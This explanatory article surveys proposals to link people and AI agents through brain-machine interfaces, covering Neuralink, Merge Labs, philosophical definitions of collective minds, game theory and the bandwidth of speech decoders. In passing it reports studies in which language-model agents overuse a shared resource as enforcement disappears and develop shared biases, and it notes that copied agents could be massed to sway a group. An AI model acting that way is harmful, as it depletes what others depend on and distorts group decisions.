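# Human-AI collectives linked by brain-machine interfaces: could people and AI agents work as one system?

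## What is proposed, and the parts such a system needs

A human-AI collective is a set of people and AI agents whose outputs influence one another and feed into joint decisions or actions. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions itself. People and software already work together through screens and keyboards. Some neuroscientists, engineers and companies want to move part of this communication to brain-machine interfaces (BMIs), also called brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). These devices record brain activity and turn it into data or commands, or stimulate the brain to deliver information. In the most ambitious versions, the people and AI agents would perceive, decide and act as one system. Nobody has built such a system, though laboratories and a few companies have built some of the parts. The proposals differ considerably in how many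 further parts they require.

### One decision, followed through

Disaster relief is a natural test case. The University of Essex's *Building trust in human-machine teams through brain-computer-interface augmentation*, which describes a research project on mixed teams, gives an example in which a disaster has ruined 90% of the farmland, but 80% of the deaths and injuries are in one major city. Somebody must decide which area gets its services back first.

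Suppose a doctor, a civil engineer, a supply officer and a team leader must decide whether to send the only repair crew to the city or to the farming valley. Three AI agents work with them. One searches satellite images for blocked roads, one tracks water and fuel, and one plans routes and can send orders to drivers.

Each of the four people wears a cap of electrodes, reads the same summary on a screen and presses a key for city or valley. The electrodes record the brain's electrical activity in the moments before the key press. A decoder, which is a program (usually a trained statistical model), then uses the recording to estimate what the person intends, perceives or is sure of. The engineers trained this decoder on earlier sessions in which the same people made choices with known right answers, so it can estimate how often a choice is right when it follows a given pattern of activity.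 For the doctor it returns 0.9, meaning that she is right about nine times in ten when her brain activity looks like this. It returns 0.6 for each of her three colleagues.

The people's choices and confidence figures go to a coordinating program, along with the agents', but the doctor's reason for being sure does not. Perhaps a hospital in the city has just told her that its generator will fail by midnight. An electrode cap cannot detect anything that specific, so the others will know it only if she tells them.

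Now the program combines the votes. The engineer, the supply officer, the leader and one agent favour the valley, each with a confidence of 0.6. The doctor, at 0.9, and two agents, at 0.7 each, favour the city. By a simple count, the crew goes to the valley, four votes to three. If the program instead weights each vote by how far its confidence exceeds 0.5, the valley gets 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, the city gets 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the crew goes to the city. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the doctor's confidence of 0.9 is justified.

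The route-planning agent drafts the order but cannot send it until the team leader approves. This makes her a human in the loop, meaning a person who must contribute to, approve or be able to stop a machine's action. An hour later the crew finds a collapsed bridge, the agent plans a new route, and the four people need to know. A message on a screen would be enough, but in a system with a full set of brain links, a device could instead stimulate each person's brain to make them see a flash of light, which the team has agreed will mean "the plan has changed". Then the cycle starts again.

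### Reading from a brain and writing to it

A BMI can have a read channel, which carries information out of the brain by recording, and a write channel, which carries information in by stimulation. Reading is much more advanced than writing.

The caps in the example record an electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint voltage that large numbers of neurons together produce at the scalp. Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, date the first EEG recording to 1924, when the method required silver wires in the patient's scalp, and trace the term "brain-computer interface" to 1973. Modern caps need no surgery, but their signal is poor because bone and skin weaken it before it reaches the sensors (Infobae, *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales*, 2026).

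Implanted electrodes avoid this problem by sitting next to the neurons. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, so fine that a surgical robot has to insert them. Chips in the implant send the signals wirelessly to an app, which decodes them. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down. In *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh, Vance describes how he moves a cursor by thinking where it should go. His threads are in the motor cortex, the area that controls movement.

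Such implants usually cover one area of the brain. They reach a few millimetres down, and going deeper risks tissue damage and scarring that weakens the signal over time, according to *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, Core Memory's interview with the founders of a rival company. They also require brain surgery, which is partly why, by Infobae's count in October 2026, only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted BMI in clinical trials.

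Writing to the brain uses magnetic or electrical stimulation. In magnetic stimulation, an operator holds a coil against the head and sends a brief, strong current through it. The changing magnetic field passes through the skull and induces a small current in the tissue underneath, which makes neurons there fire. The person may see a flash if the coil is over the visual area at the back of the head, or a finger may twitch if it is over the motor area. Electrical stimulation drives current into the tissue directly, either diffusely through pads on the scalp or more locally through implanted electrodes.

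All of these methods activate a patch of tissue. Nobody knows which pattern of activity, across which neurons, would amount to the thought that a bridge is down, so a write channel today has to work as a prearranged code, like the flash in the example. A brain-to-brain interface uses a computer to connect a read channel from one brain to a write channel into another. Martins and colleagues date the first reported direct transmission between two people to 2014. Because people already take in speech, text and pictures through their eyes and ears, a design that uses those senses for the return path loses very little at present.

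### What researchers have proposed to connect

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis calls several brains that work together as one computing device a "Brainet". Electrodes record from each brain, and a computer combines the signals into one output. In some versions, the computer also stimulates the brains in return. His group has tried Brainets in rats and monkeys. A Brainet includes no AI agent, since the computer only connects the brains that perform the task.

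The Essex project comes closest to the relief team. Riccardo Poli leads it in the UK and Maryam Shanechi in the US, and the US Office of the Secretary of Defense and the UK Ministry of Defence jointly sponsor it. The proposed adaptive joint cognitive system has three components: a BMI that assists the human decision makers, AI systems that learn and decide independently and act as team members "on par with the humans", and another AI that coordinates everybody and integrates their decisions. Essex's work includes looking for signs of confidence in EEG and behaviour, and building the AI members. These are still aims, and the project is intended to end with a prototype. The parity applies only among the team members, because the coordinating AI decides how much each member's judgement counts.

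Zhaohui Wu, Gang Pan and colleagues at Zhejiang University have developed more abstract frameworks for "cyborg intelligence". These arrange biological and machine abilities in layers, from sensing and movement at the bottom to goals and plans at the top, with neural interfaces connecting the two sides. The layers are mainly useful for classifying devices. A cursor implant connects person and machine near the bottom, whereas a collective that shares its goals would need a connection near the top.

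The brain/cloud interface of Martins and colleagues is by far the most demanding design. It would connect a person's whole brain to remote computers using "neuralnanorobots", microscopic machines that would travel through the blood vessels and cross into the brain. One type would sit where each neuron starts its outgoing signal, another inside the glial cells that surround neurons, and a third beside the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Together they would monitor about 86 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses, and send up to 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second through optical fibres inside the head to a supercomputer. People could draw on human knowledge directly. They could also experience episodes of another willing person's life, which the paper calls "transparent shadowing".

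Neuralink's implant has one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. The data rate in the proposal is uncertain. It rests on an estimate of 4.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic spikes per second across the brain, which works out at about 13 bits per spike, but the published estimates that Martins and colleagues cite for the brain's electrical data processing range from about 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>29</sup> bits per second. Because these estimates differ by up to eighteen orders of magnitude, nobody can say how large a channel the design would need.

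The 2019 paper suggested that the technology might arrive within 20 to 30 years, between 2039 and 2049. Neither the robots nor the factory that would make them exists. Robert Freitas, one of the paper's co-authors, leads a collaboration with Ralph Merkle to build the first such factory. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose prediction of a cloud-connected neocortex opens the paper, has since become an adviser to Subsense, a company that wants to bring nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a headset. Subsense displayed a nonfunctional mock-up of the headset at its 2026 event, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

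The global brain is an older idea that hardly needs BMIs. Kyriazis (2015), in *Systems neuroscience in focus*, defines it as a self-organising system of all the people connected by communication technology, plus whatever emerges from their connections. Its units are "noemes", his term for a person's own brain function combined with the part they have handed over to digital tools. Brain-to-brain interfaces might become part of it later. For now, he advises people to build up a social media presence and use the same username everywhere.

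He also argues that people should become more closely connected, based on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. As Kyriazis puts the law, a system is stable only if its control mechanism has more possible states than the thing it controls. He reasons that because technology keeps getting more complex, people must increase their brain function, mostly by using or merging with technology, to keep the wider system stable. The step from the law to merging is weak, because better software or an institution with more staff would also add states to the control mechanism without a link to anyone's brain.

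### What Neuralink and Merge Labs say they want

Neuralink describes its mission as restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and unlocking "human potential tomorrow". That description doesn't mention AI, but the people who run the company do. Vance reports that Musk thinks humans and machines may become one, an event Silicon Valley calls "the Merge". Musk has separately argued that merging would make AI safer. DJ Seo, the company's president, gave a talk in May 2026 that Neuralink says was about how to build "the bridge between the human brain and AI".

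Neuralink currently runs a set of medical trials. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a pivotal trial for people with ALS, a nerve disease that causes paralysis (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Recruitment was open by early December. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational, because permission for a trial is not approval of the implant.

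One small prototype connects a person to an AI agent. Neuralink's engineers built it during a 72-hour engineering session with a participant in the company's speech trial. When the user thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink" and a task, the feature starts an agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* reported it in October 2026. The feature could matter a great deal to someone who cannot speak. It is a modest step towards a collective, because the agent receives an order of the kind that other people speak or type, and nothing combines its judgement with the user's.

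Merge Labs has the more explicit aim. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". OpenAI expects AI systems to interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy brain signals. It has an interest in this work because it sells the AI that people would be reaching, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is a co-founder of Merge Labs in a personal capacity. But the benefit OpenAI describes is a more natural way for anyone to interact with AI, which would be a better input device for one person at a time and well short of a team that thinks as one system.

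Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. Sound waves can travel many centimetres into the brain, and proteins attached to the neurons would make their activity easier to detect. Ultrasound might also alter that activity, which would provide a write channel. Delivering the proteins would presumably require gene therapy, and Core Memory notes that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through an adult brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take "many years", while Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* estimates decades. By October 2026 the company had not said publicly which applications it would offer.

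The table below counts a link only if it runs through a BMI, so screens and speech do not qualify.

| Proposal | Person to machine | Person to person | Machine to person | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined relief team | Yes | No; a program pools the votes | Optional | EEG caps, decoders and AI agents, but no such team |
| Nicolelis's Brainets | Yes | Yes, in some versions | Yes, in some versions | Experiments with animals |
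| The Essex project | Yes, by EEG | None in the stated plan | None in the stated plan | EEG reading; the full system is an aim |
| Cyborg intelligence | Yes | Not essential | Yes | Links for movement and simple sensation, none for goals or plans |
| The brain/cloud interface of Martins and colleagues | Yes, from every neuron | Yes | Yes | None of the nanorobots |
| The global brain | Optional | Optional | Optional | The internet, plus laboratory brain links between a few people |
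| Neuralink | Yes | No; its "telepathy" means control of devices, as The Debrief explains | Planned, to restore vision | Implants in more than 30 people and a prototype command to one AI agent |
| Merge Labs | Yes | None announced | Possibly, by ultrasound | Early research, no product |

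## When a group of linked agents counts as one system

Connected people and machines may form one system or remain several systems that exchange signals. The proposals use words such as "joint", "collective" and "merge", but what the members share differs greatly between arrangements. Four grades of unity help to distinguish these arrangements.

- Members share information when what one of them detects or knows reaches the others in time to affect what they do.
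- They make a joint decision when their separate outputs go into one choice, whether through a vote, a weighting program or plain discussion.
- They hold shared goals over time when the group pursues the same ends from one decision to the next and adapts its methods, even as members disagree or leave.
- They form a single consciousness when one subject has the experiences that several subjects would otherwise have separately.

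The list runs from the weakest claim to the strongest, but a stronger claim can be true of a group even when a weaker one is not. For example, people who vote by mail and never meet make a joint decision without sharing any information.

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* divides unity more coarsely, into two kinds. "Rational unity" covers shared beliefs, intentions and deliberation, while "phenomenological unity" covers people in some sense seeing, feeling or hearing the same thing. Both come in degrees, depending on how much the members share and for how long. But two people could have exactly matching experiences and still be two people, so phenomenological unity in this sense does not guarantee a single consciousness.

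Most of the proposals need only the first two grades. The imagined relief team shares information and makes one decision, but its goal of saving lives comes from the organisation that sent it. The Essex project and Nicolelis's Brainets need little more than a joint output. Cyborg intelligence, as Wu and Pan describe it, includes goals and plans in its top layer, so a full version would need the third grade. The brain/cloud interface would mostly share information, and even its "transparent shadowing", in which one person visits another's experience, presupposes two people. Kyriazis's global brain needs only shared information. The devices that Neuralink and Merge Labs have announced need only the first grade, for one user at a time. Musk's "Merge" seems to need the third or fourth, but nobody has specified it well enough to tell which.

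### Definitions and awkward cases

Four cases are useful for testing the several definitions of when a group of linked agents counts as one system. The first is a company that uses AI agents. The second is a set of voters who never interact but whose choices are pooled by a program. The third is a laboratory experiment in which three monkeys move one marker through brain interfaces, each controlling only two of its three axes of movement. The fourth is a pair of twins born joined at the head.

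In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) first count any linked pair or group as a collective mind if its members sense, think or decide together in real time. This definition is so broad that it would include two friends choosing a restaurant over the telephone.

Philosophers usually require more for an action to count as joint. Michael Bratman holds that two people do something together only if each intends that they do it, each intends to do it because of the other's intention and through plans that fit together, and both know all this. John Searle requires every participant to have an intention of the form "we intend". The monkeys fail both tests because none of them knew that the others existed. Yet they completed a task that none could have completed alone, and Lyreskog and colleagues think it natural to say that they did it as a collective.

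They therefore redefine a collective mind as a network that senses, thinks or decides in real time, challenges existing models of collective action, and can act without any member intending or feeling the collaboration. This excludes an ordinary group chat. It also has the odd result that if philosophers improved their account of joint action until it covered the monkeys, the monkeys would stop being a collective mind, even though nothing in the laboratory had changed.

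The same paper sorts the technology by how directly it acts on the brain and how many directions information flows in. Present brain-to-brain interfaces are direct but send information mostly one way, while software that pools thousands of opinions is indirect and sends it in many directions. A "MacroMind" would be high on both scales and, in its strong form, would give rise to a new joint entity. The scales describe how the members are connected, but they don't specify when those connections would produce such an entity.

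Hybrid intelligence, by contrast, is defined by performance. Dellermann and colleagues (2019) define it as the ability to reach complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, with better results than either achieves alone and with each continuing to learn from the other. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) treats this definition as the established one. A company could meet it in March and fail to meet it in April if an update made its AI agents better on their own than with the staff, even if the company's parts were as closely connected as before.

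Group agency comes closest to the third grade. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List builds on his earlier work with Philip Pettit and gives three conditions that any agent must meet. It represents how things are, it represents how it would like them to be, and it can act on the world to achieve what it wants, given how it takes things to be. List thinks firms, courts and states meet these conditions, and his argument rests on how social scientists explain their behaviour. Economists ascribe beliefs and goals to the firm itself, and political scientists do the same with states. If nobody can make sense of the behaviour without ascribing beliefs and goals to the group, that is a provisional reason to think the group has them.

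On List's view, strikers or villagers who build a well together don't qualify. They may share intentions and gain from cooperating, but the agency remains with the individuals. A group can qualify even if its members disagree, so long as its overall behaviour still calls for treating it as an agent. The three monkeys probably don't qualify, because an observer can predict the marker from each animal's signals and the rule by which the computer combines them. Attributing a goal to the trio would not improve the prediction. By contrast, predicting the behaviour of a firm of ten thousand people from its individual members would be hopeless.

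The existence of group agents is still disputed. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts them with Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals align their intentions. If there are only well-synchronised individuals, the third grade is a convenient way of describing them, and linking their brains would not change that.

Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced the idea of the extended mind in 1998, using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, much as somebody else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds. They allowed that another person might serve the same purpose. Even then, Otto would be one person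 whose memory lies partly outside his head, and the theory gives no reason to think that he and his helper would be a single agent.

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) divides pairings of humans and AI into three classes. In instrumental hybrids, the AI is a tool under close human control. In co-operative hybrids, which include loosely coupled organisations, both sides have abilities of their own and must keep their goals compatible. In integrated hybrids, the two are so tightly coupled that perception, control and decision-making are spread across the biological and artificial parts. This last class includes future brain-computer interfaces, but it doesn't require a brain link, since it also includes people in very close, sustained exchange with a language model. The scheme describes pairs and would have to be extended to cover groups.

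| Definition | Company using AI agents | Pooled voters who never interact | Three monkeys moving one marker | Twins joined at the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective mind, first version | Yes, while members work together live | Doubtful; they decide in parallel | Yes | Yes, for whatever both sense |
| Collective mind, revised | Usually no; staff know they are acting for it | Possibly, if the voting is live | Yes | Possibly |
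| Hybrid intelligence | Only if the mixture beats people alone and AI alone, and both learn | No, unless AI contributes | No; there is no AI member | No; there is no AI member |
| Group agency | Yes, with or without the AI | No | Probably not | Only if they hold goals as a pair |
| Extended mind | An AI agent might extend one employee's mind | No | No | One twin's eyes might serve the other's mind |
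| Integrated hybrid | Usually co-operative instead | No | No | No |

The pooled voters do badly on almost every criterion, which matters because the more practical proposals would also pool judgments. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, class such cases as "wisdom of crowds", where someone aggregates independent judgments, usually by averaging. They reserve "collective intelligence" for groups whose members interact and adapt to one another, though they acknowledge that the literature often blurs the two. A team whose electrode caps feed a program that weights each member's judgment could make excellent joint decisions and still be a crowd in this sense.

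### From a faster link to a single agent

None of these definitions mentions bandwidth, yet many hopes for brain links depend on it. The reasoning behind them draws on a comparison that Paul Churchland made in 1988, which Danaher and Petersen use to argue that a hivemind is feasible. Set out premise by premise, it goes like this:

1. The two halves of a human brain are largely independent systems that exchange signals through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres.
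2. This exchange is what makes them one agent.
3. A device could carry a comparable exchange between two people's brains, and the brains could learn to use it.
4. Whatever unites two half-brains in one skull would also unite brains in separate skulls.
5. Therefore a fast enough link would turn two people into one agent.

Danaher and Petersen also cite Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola's idea of an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would join smoothly to two or more brains at once. This is a concrete example of premise 3, an engineering claim that may or may not come true.

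Premise 2 is the weak one. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in some people with severe epilepsy. The halves of the brain can then respond separately in experiments that show each half different things, which gives the premise some support. But in daily life these patients mostly go on behaving as one person. The two halves still share a brainstem and a body, and throughout life they are affected by the same events, such as a burn from touching a stove. Two people linked by a cable would still have separate bodies and could face different consequences.

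Premise 4 is more plausible for consciousness. *System, Subsystem, Hive* considers whether the United States might be conscious, given the many complex interactions among its people. It concludes that the country is only an aggregate of separate minds, because causal interactions between people are far sparser than those between the neurons in one brain. The paper leaves open that connecting brains densely enough could fuse them. That would take far more connections than today's implants have, however fast each one became.

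One objection to the argument is that firms already act as units without any brain link, using meetings, contracts, accounts and records that outlast the staff. This shows only that a link is unnecessary, while the argument is that a link would be enough. But it weakens the case for explaining unity by bandwidth, since firms get their unity from rules about who decides what. Danaher and Petersen would reply that the unity of large groups is often tenuous and temporary, and that technology could strengthen it. That seems fair, though the technology they have in mind here is mostly networked sensors and ordinary connected devices.

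The more damaging objection is that a link lets agents share information but does not give them common goals. Two negotiators who could read all of each other's thoughts might only understand more precisely why they disagree. The nearest natural case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. They still have separate tastes and personalities, and they quarrel.

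A write channel might give people common goals by changing what they want. Lyreskog and colleagues consider future interfaces that induce new desires or intentions in the person who receives the signal. But whether people ended up with common goals would depend on the content of the signal, and the same channel could just as easily implant conflicting ones. It would also be changing the members rather than helping them understand each other.

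### Two games

Simple games make this objection precise. Hemmatian and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which a group has to settle on matching choices, from cooperation, in which members have to keep doing something that helps the group but leaves them individually worse off. Communication helps much more with coordination than with cooperation.

The standard example of coordination is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. In a relief operation, two crews might each choose between repairing a bridge, which takes both of them, and making small deliveries alone. The first number in each cell is crew A's payoff and the second is crew B's.

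| | B repairs the bridge | B makes deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs the bridge | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A makes deliveries | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks B will go to the bridge with probability *p*, going there is worth 4*p* to A on average, and deliveries are worth 3 for certain. A should go only if *p* is above 3/4. Two crews that cannot communicate may well stay away, even though both would prefer to meet there.

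A radio message is enough to solve this. If B intends to make deliveries, it gets 3 whatever A does, so it gains nothing by lying about its plans. Once each crew believes the other, going to the bridge is best for both. (Small changes to the payoffs can spoil this. If a crew making deliveries did slightly better when the other crew was away at the bridge, say 3.5 in place of 3, it would have a motive to announce a repair it did not intend. Robert Aumann made this point in 1990.)

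Now suppose that each crew holds some spare fuel and can either share it or keep it. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A keeps | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by keeping and 3 by sharing. If B keeps, A gets 1 by keeping and 0 by sharing. Keeping is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both keep their fuel and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by sharing. Talking doesn't help, because each crew wants the other to believe its promise to share but has reason to break that promise. Knowing the other side's plan doesn't help either, because even if A were certain that B was about to share, A would still do better by keeping.

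Commitment does help. If both crews accept a 3-point fine for keeping fuel, a crew that keeps its fuel scores 2 when the other shares and −2 when the other keeps. Sharing scores 3 and 0 in the same two cases, so it is now the better choice whatever the other crew does. Any fine above 2 points has this effect, and a firm imposes the equivalent through contracts and the threat of dismissal.

A channel that is harder to fake than speech could change the result. Suppose a decoder could read each crew leader's settled policy before either crew acted. Each leader either always keeps the fuel or shares if and only if the decoder classifies the other leader as a conditional sharer. If each reading is independently right 90% of the time, two conditional sharers average 2.89 points each, while a leader who always keeps gets only 1.4 against a conditional sharer. Against a leader who always keeps, a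 conditional sharer gets 0.9 and another keeper gets 1. Each leader therefore does best by matching the other's policy, which turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. With these payoffs, this requires the decoder to be right more than about 63% of the time.

However, the leaders must be unable to change their policies after the reading. If they can, each will sincerely intend to share during the scan and then reconsider. A channel that is hard to fake can therefore make a commitment visible, but something else has to make it binding. Today's decoders are also far from reading a policy, since they estimate a movement or a degree of confidence around the moment of acting. People can also copy, reset and reconfigure AI agents at will, as Hemmatian and colleagues point out, so the agent that someone inspects today may not be the one that holds the fuel tomorrow.

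Groups consisting only of language-model agents offer a rough check, because their members already exchange messages quickly and almost without loss. The studies that Hemmatian and colleagues review found that these agents still falter in repeated games that require them to build and maintain cooperation, and that they overuse a shared resource more as it becomes scarce or as enforcement disappears. This fits the second table, since faster messages did not remove the need for rules.

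Solé and colleagues note that when independent units combined into a higher-level individual during evolution, as cells did in forming bodies, they needed mechanisms to align their incentives and suppress conflict. They see no guarantee that close coupling between people and AI will bring such mechanisms. If the person can no longer monitor and restrain the coupled system, it may amplify errors, dependency or delusions.

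### A city or a single mind

Large groups of people and AI agents may come to resemble a society more than a mind if they are united mainly by rules and commitments. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue for this view and expect intelligence to grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind". They work in a Google research team and draw largely on history. Language, writing, law and bureaucracy all made people collectively more capable by organising them, without improving anyone's brain. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

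They expect people to move in and out of mixed groups many times a day, with one person directing many agents in some groups and one agent serving many people in others. In their account, which does not involve brain links, institutions hold such a society together. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and AI agents will need similar roles, including some for checking other AI systems.

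Their experimental evidence is less decisive than the history. In earlier work with colleagues, Evans and Agüera y Arcas found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among several perspectives as they work on a problem, and that encouraging this debate improved accuracy. But the debate takes place inside one model, which most people would call one system. The result suggests that internal argument is useful, but it doesn't show whether the arguing parties need to be separate agents.

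The disagreement with those who hope for a hivemind is also narrower than it sounds. A city shares information, makes joint decisions through its council and can pursue a plan for decades, so it can reach the first three grades, but it has no single consciousness. A collective organised like a city would still offer most of the practical benefits that companies and engineers promise, such as better decisions and faster coordination. Danaher and Petersen defend going much further, to a society whose members have "dissolved" into the collective and no longer exist as separate agents.

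### When denser links make a group worse

Closer connection can also make a group's decisions worse. Network researchers picture a problem as a landscape in which height represents the quality of a solution. An easy problem is a smooth landscape with one hill, while a hard problem is a rugged one with many peaks, where a searcher can get stuck on a low peak. In the human experiments that Hemmatian and colleagues review, densely connected groups did best on smooth landscapes because good solutions spread quickly. Groups with fewer connections did better on rugged landscapes because their members explored different places for longer, while the dense groups settled too soon on the first decent peak.

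Similarly, when people see one another's estimates, their answers become more alike, the group's error rises and everyone becomes more confident. Connected groups reliably reach agreement, but what they agree on tends to be accurate only if influence is not concentrated in a few prominent members. Groups also benefit from members who approach a problem differently, unless they differ so much that they cannot work together.

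Language-model agents show a similar pattern. Moderately sparse networks performed best because agents in very sparse ones couldn't pool what they knew, while very dense ones spread every mistake to everyone. Agents that were each unbiased when tested alone also developed a strong shared bias through interaction, a finding with no known human counterpart.

Researchers have studied mixed groups much less, and Hemmatian and colleagues present some of their claims about them as conjecture. Because an AI agent passes messages on faster than a person could, they expect one at the centre of a network to speed up agreement and, on hard problems, to make the group agree too early. Copying is another risk, because a handful of near-identical agents can fill many places in a network and make a group look large and varied when much of it is one model repeated. Experiments with people have found that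 a committed minority of roughly a quarter can overturn an established convention. Where agents are easy to copy, someone could assemble such a minority with little effort.

These studies mostly connected people by ordinary means, so they cannot show what a brain link would do. But if it worked as its advocates hope, it would be a very fast, dense connection, the kind that did worst on hard problems. Adding connections gradually may avoid this problem. Networks that start sparse and become denser can beat any fixed arrangement, because members first search separately and then combine what they have found. For the relief team, that would mean recording the doctor's and the engineer's judgements before they or the AI agents see what the others think.

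## How much a brain-machine interface can carry

A brain link connects a group more closely only if it carries something that speech, text and pictures do not already carry. At present it carries less than they do. A man who has used an implanted speech decoder at home for nearly two years communicates at about a third of the speed of conversation. Brain stimulation, which can only carry prearranged codes, would probably be even slower.

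### From voltage to words

That man has ALS and can no longer speak intelligibly. When he tries to speak, the neurons that would move his lips, tongue and larynx still fire. Four implanted arrays of 64 electrodes each pick up this activity, and a rack of computers turns it into text (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech*).

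1. *Recording.* Each of the 256 electrodes samples the voltage around it 30,000 times a second, so the system takes in about 7.7 million readings every second.
2. *Cleaning.* Software keeps the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 cycles per second, where the brief spikes of single neurons show up, and subtracts noise that appears across a whole array at once.
3. *Features.* For each electrode, the software counts how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which is a rough count of nearby spikes, and measures the strength of the signal. This gives 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
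4. *Decoding.* Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the recent features into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English, plus silence and a blank. Language models then look for the word sequence, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, that best fits both the sounds and ordinary English.
5. *Output and feedback.* The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of the man's old voice can read them out. He then rates the sentence or corrects it, using an eye tracker or a brain-controlled cursor.

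He also controls the cursor through the same electrodes. When he imagines moving his hand, a second decoder converts the features into the cursor's speed and direction.

The errors can be hard to spot because the language model in step 4 replaces a misread sound with a plausible word. A listener hears fluent English and cannot tell which part is wrong. For example, one decoded sentence was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which the man rated as mostly correct.

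### Why every user needs a separate decoder

Researchers show the man a sentence, he tries to say it, and they adjust the network until it predicts the right sounds from his brain activity. Sentences that he confirmed at home later served as further training data. A decoder trained on one person won't simply work on another, because the electrodes sit beside different neurons and brains organise the same activity differently. Some people never get reliable control, even after extensive training. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 15–30% of users.

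Decoders also become less accurate over time, because tissue reacts to the electrodes, signals vary from day to day, and users change their habits. The man with ALS began by trying to voice his words and later switched to mouthing them silently, which tired him less. His speech decoder adjusts by learning a small correction for each day and retraining in the background on new sentences. It keeps an update only if the update improves its performance on sentences held back for testing. The cursor needs more upkeep, and with the newest decoder he spent about nine minutes a day calibrating it.

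The drift is slower than these precautions might suggest. On three of the four arrays, the pattern of speech-related activity stayed recognisably similar across 18 months. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes another person with ALS whose implant, on the surface of the brain, decoded six spoken commands for three months without recalibration. But six commands are much easier to tell apart than 39 sounds. Each person who joins a collective through an implant adds more training and upkeep, whereas a newcomer who can talk needs no calibration.

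### Counting the bits

Engineers compare interfaces by their information transfer rate, the number of bits per second that a channel delivers after allowing for its errors. For a user who picks one option from a set, the standard formula is:

*B* = log<sub>2</sub> *N* + *P* log<sub>2</sub> *P* + (1 − *P*) log<sub>2</sub> [(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)]

*B* is the number of bits each selection carries, *N* is the number of options, and *P* is the probability that the decoder picks the option the user meant. The first term is the number of bits per selection that a perfect decoder would deliver. The other two terms are zero or negative and reduce that number by the uncertainty that errors cause.

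Suppose a user chooses among eight targets, the decoder is right 90% of the time, and each selection takes two seconds.

- log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3
- 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 = −0.14
- 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub> (0.1 / 7) = −0.61

So *B* is 2.25 bits, and the rate is 2.25 / 2, or about 1.1 bits per second. Although only one selection in ten is wrong, the errors reduce the rate by a quarter, because the receiver can't identify them.

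A choice between two options, such as the relief team's choice between the city and the valley, carries at most one bit, and at 90% accuracy it carries 0.53 bits. A better implant cannot raise the one-bit limit, so the team would have to offer more options or ask more often to get more information.

The formula assumes that all options are equally likely and that errors fall evenly on the wrong ones. Neither assumption holds for language. For example, an "e" is far more likely than a "q" after "th". For text, a common shortcut is to use Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character, because much of it is predictable. At five characters per word, dividing words per minute by 12 then gives bits per second.

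### What the best systems deliver

At home, the man in the trial by Card and colleagues produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. He rated 53% of them as exactly right, corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly right. When he copied sentences that researchers gave him, more than 99% of the words came out correctly at 31 words per minute if he tried to voice them, and 96.5% at 50 words per minute if he mouthed them silently. His previous device, a head-controlled mouse, had let him write about six words per minute.

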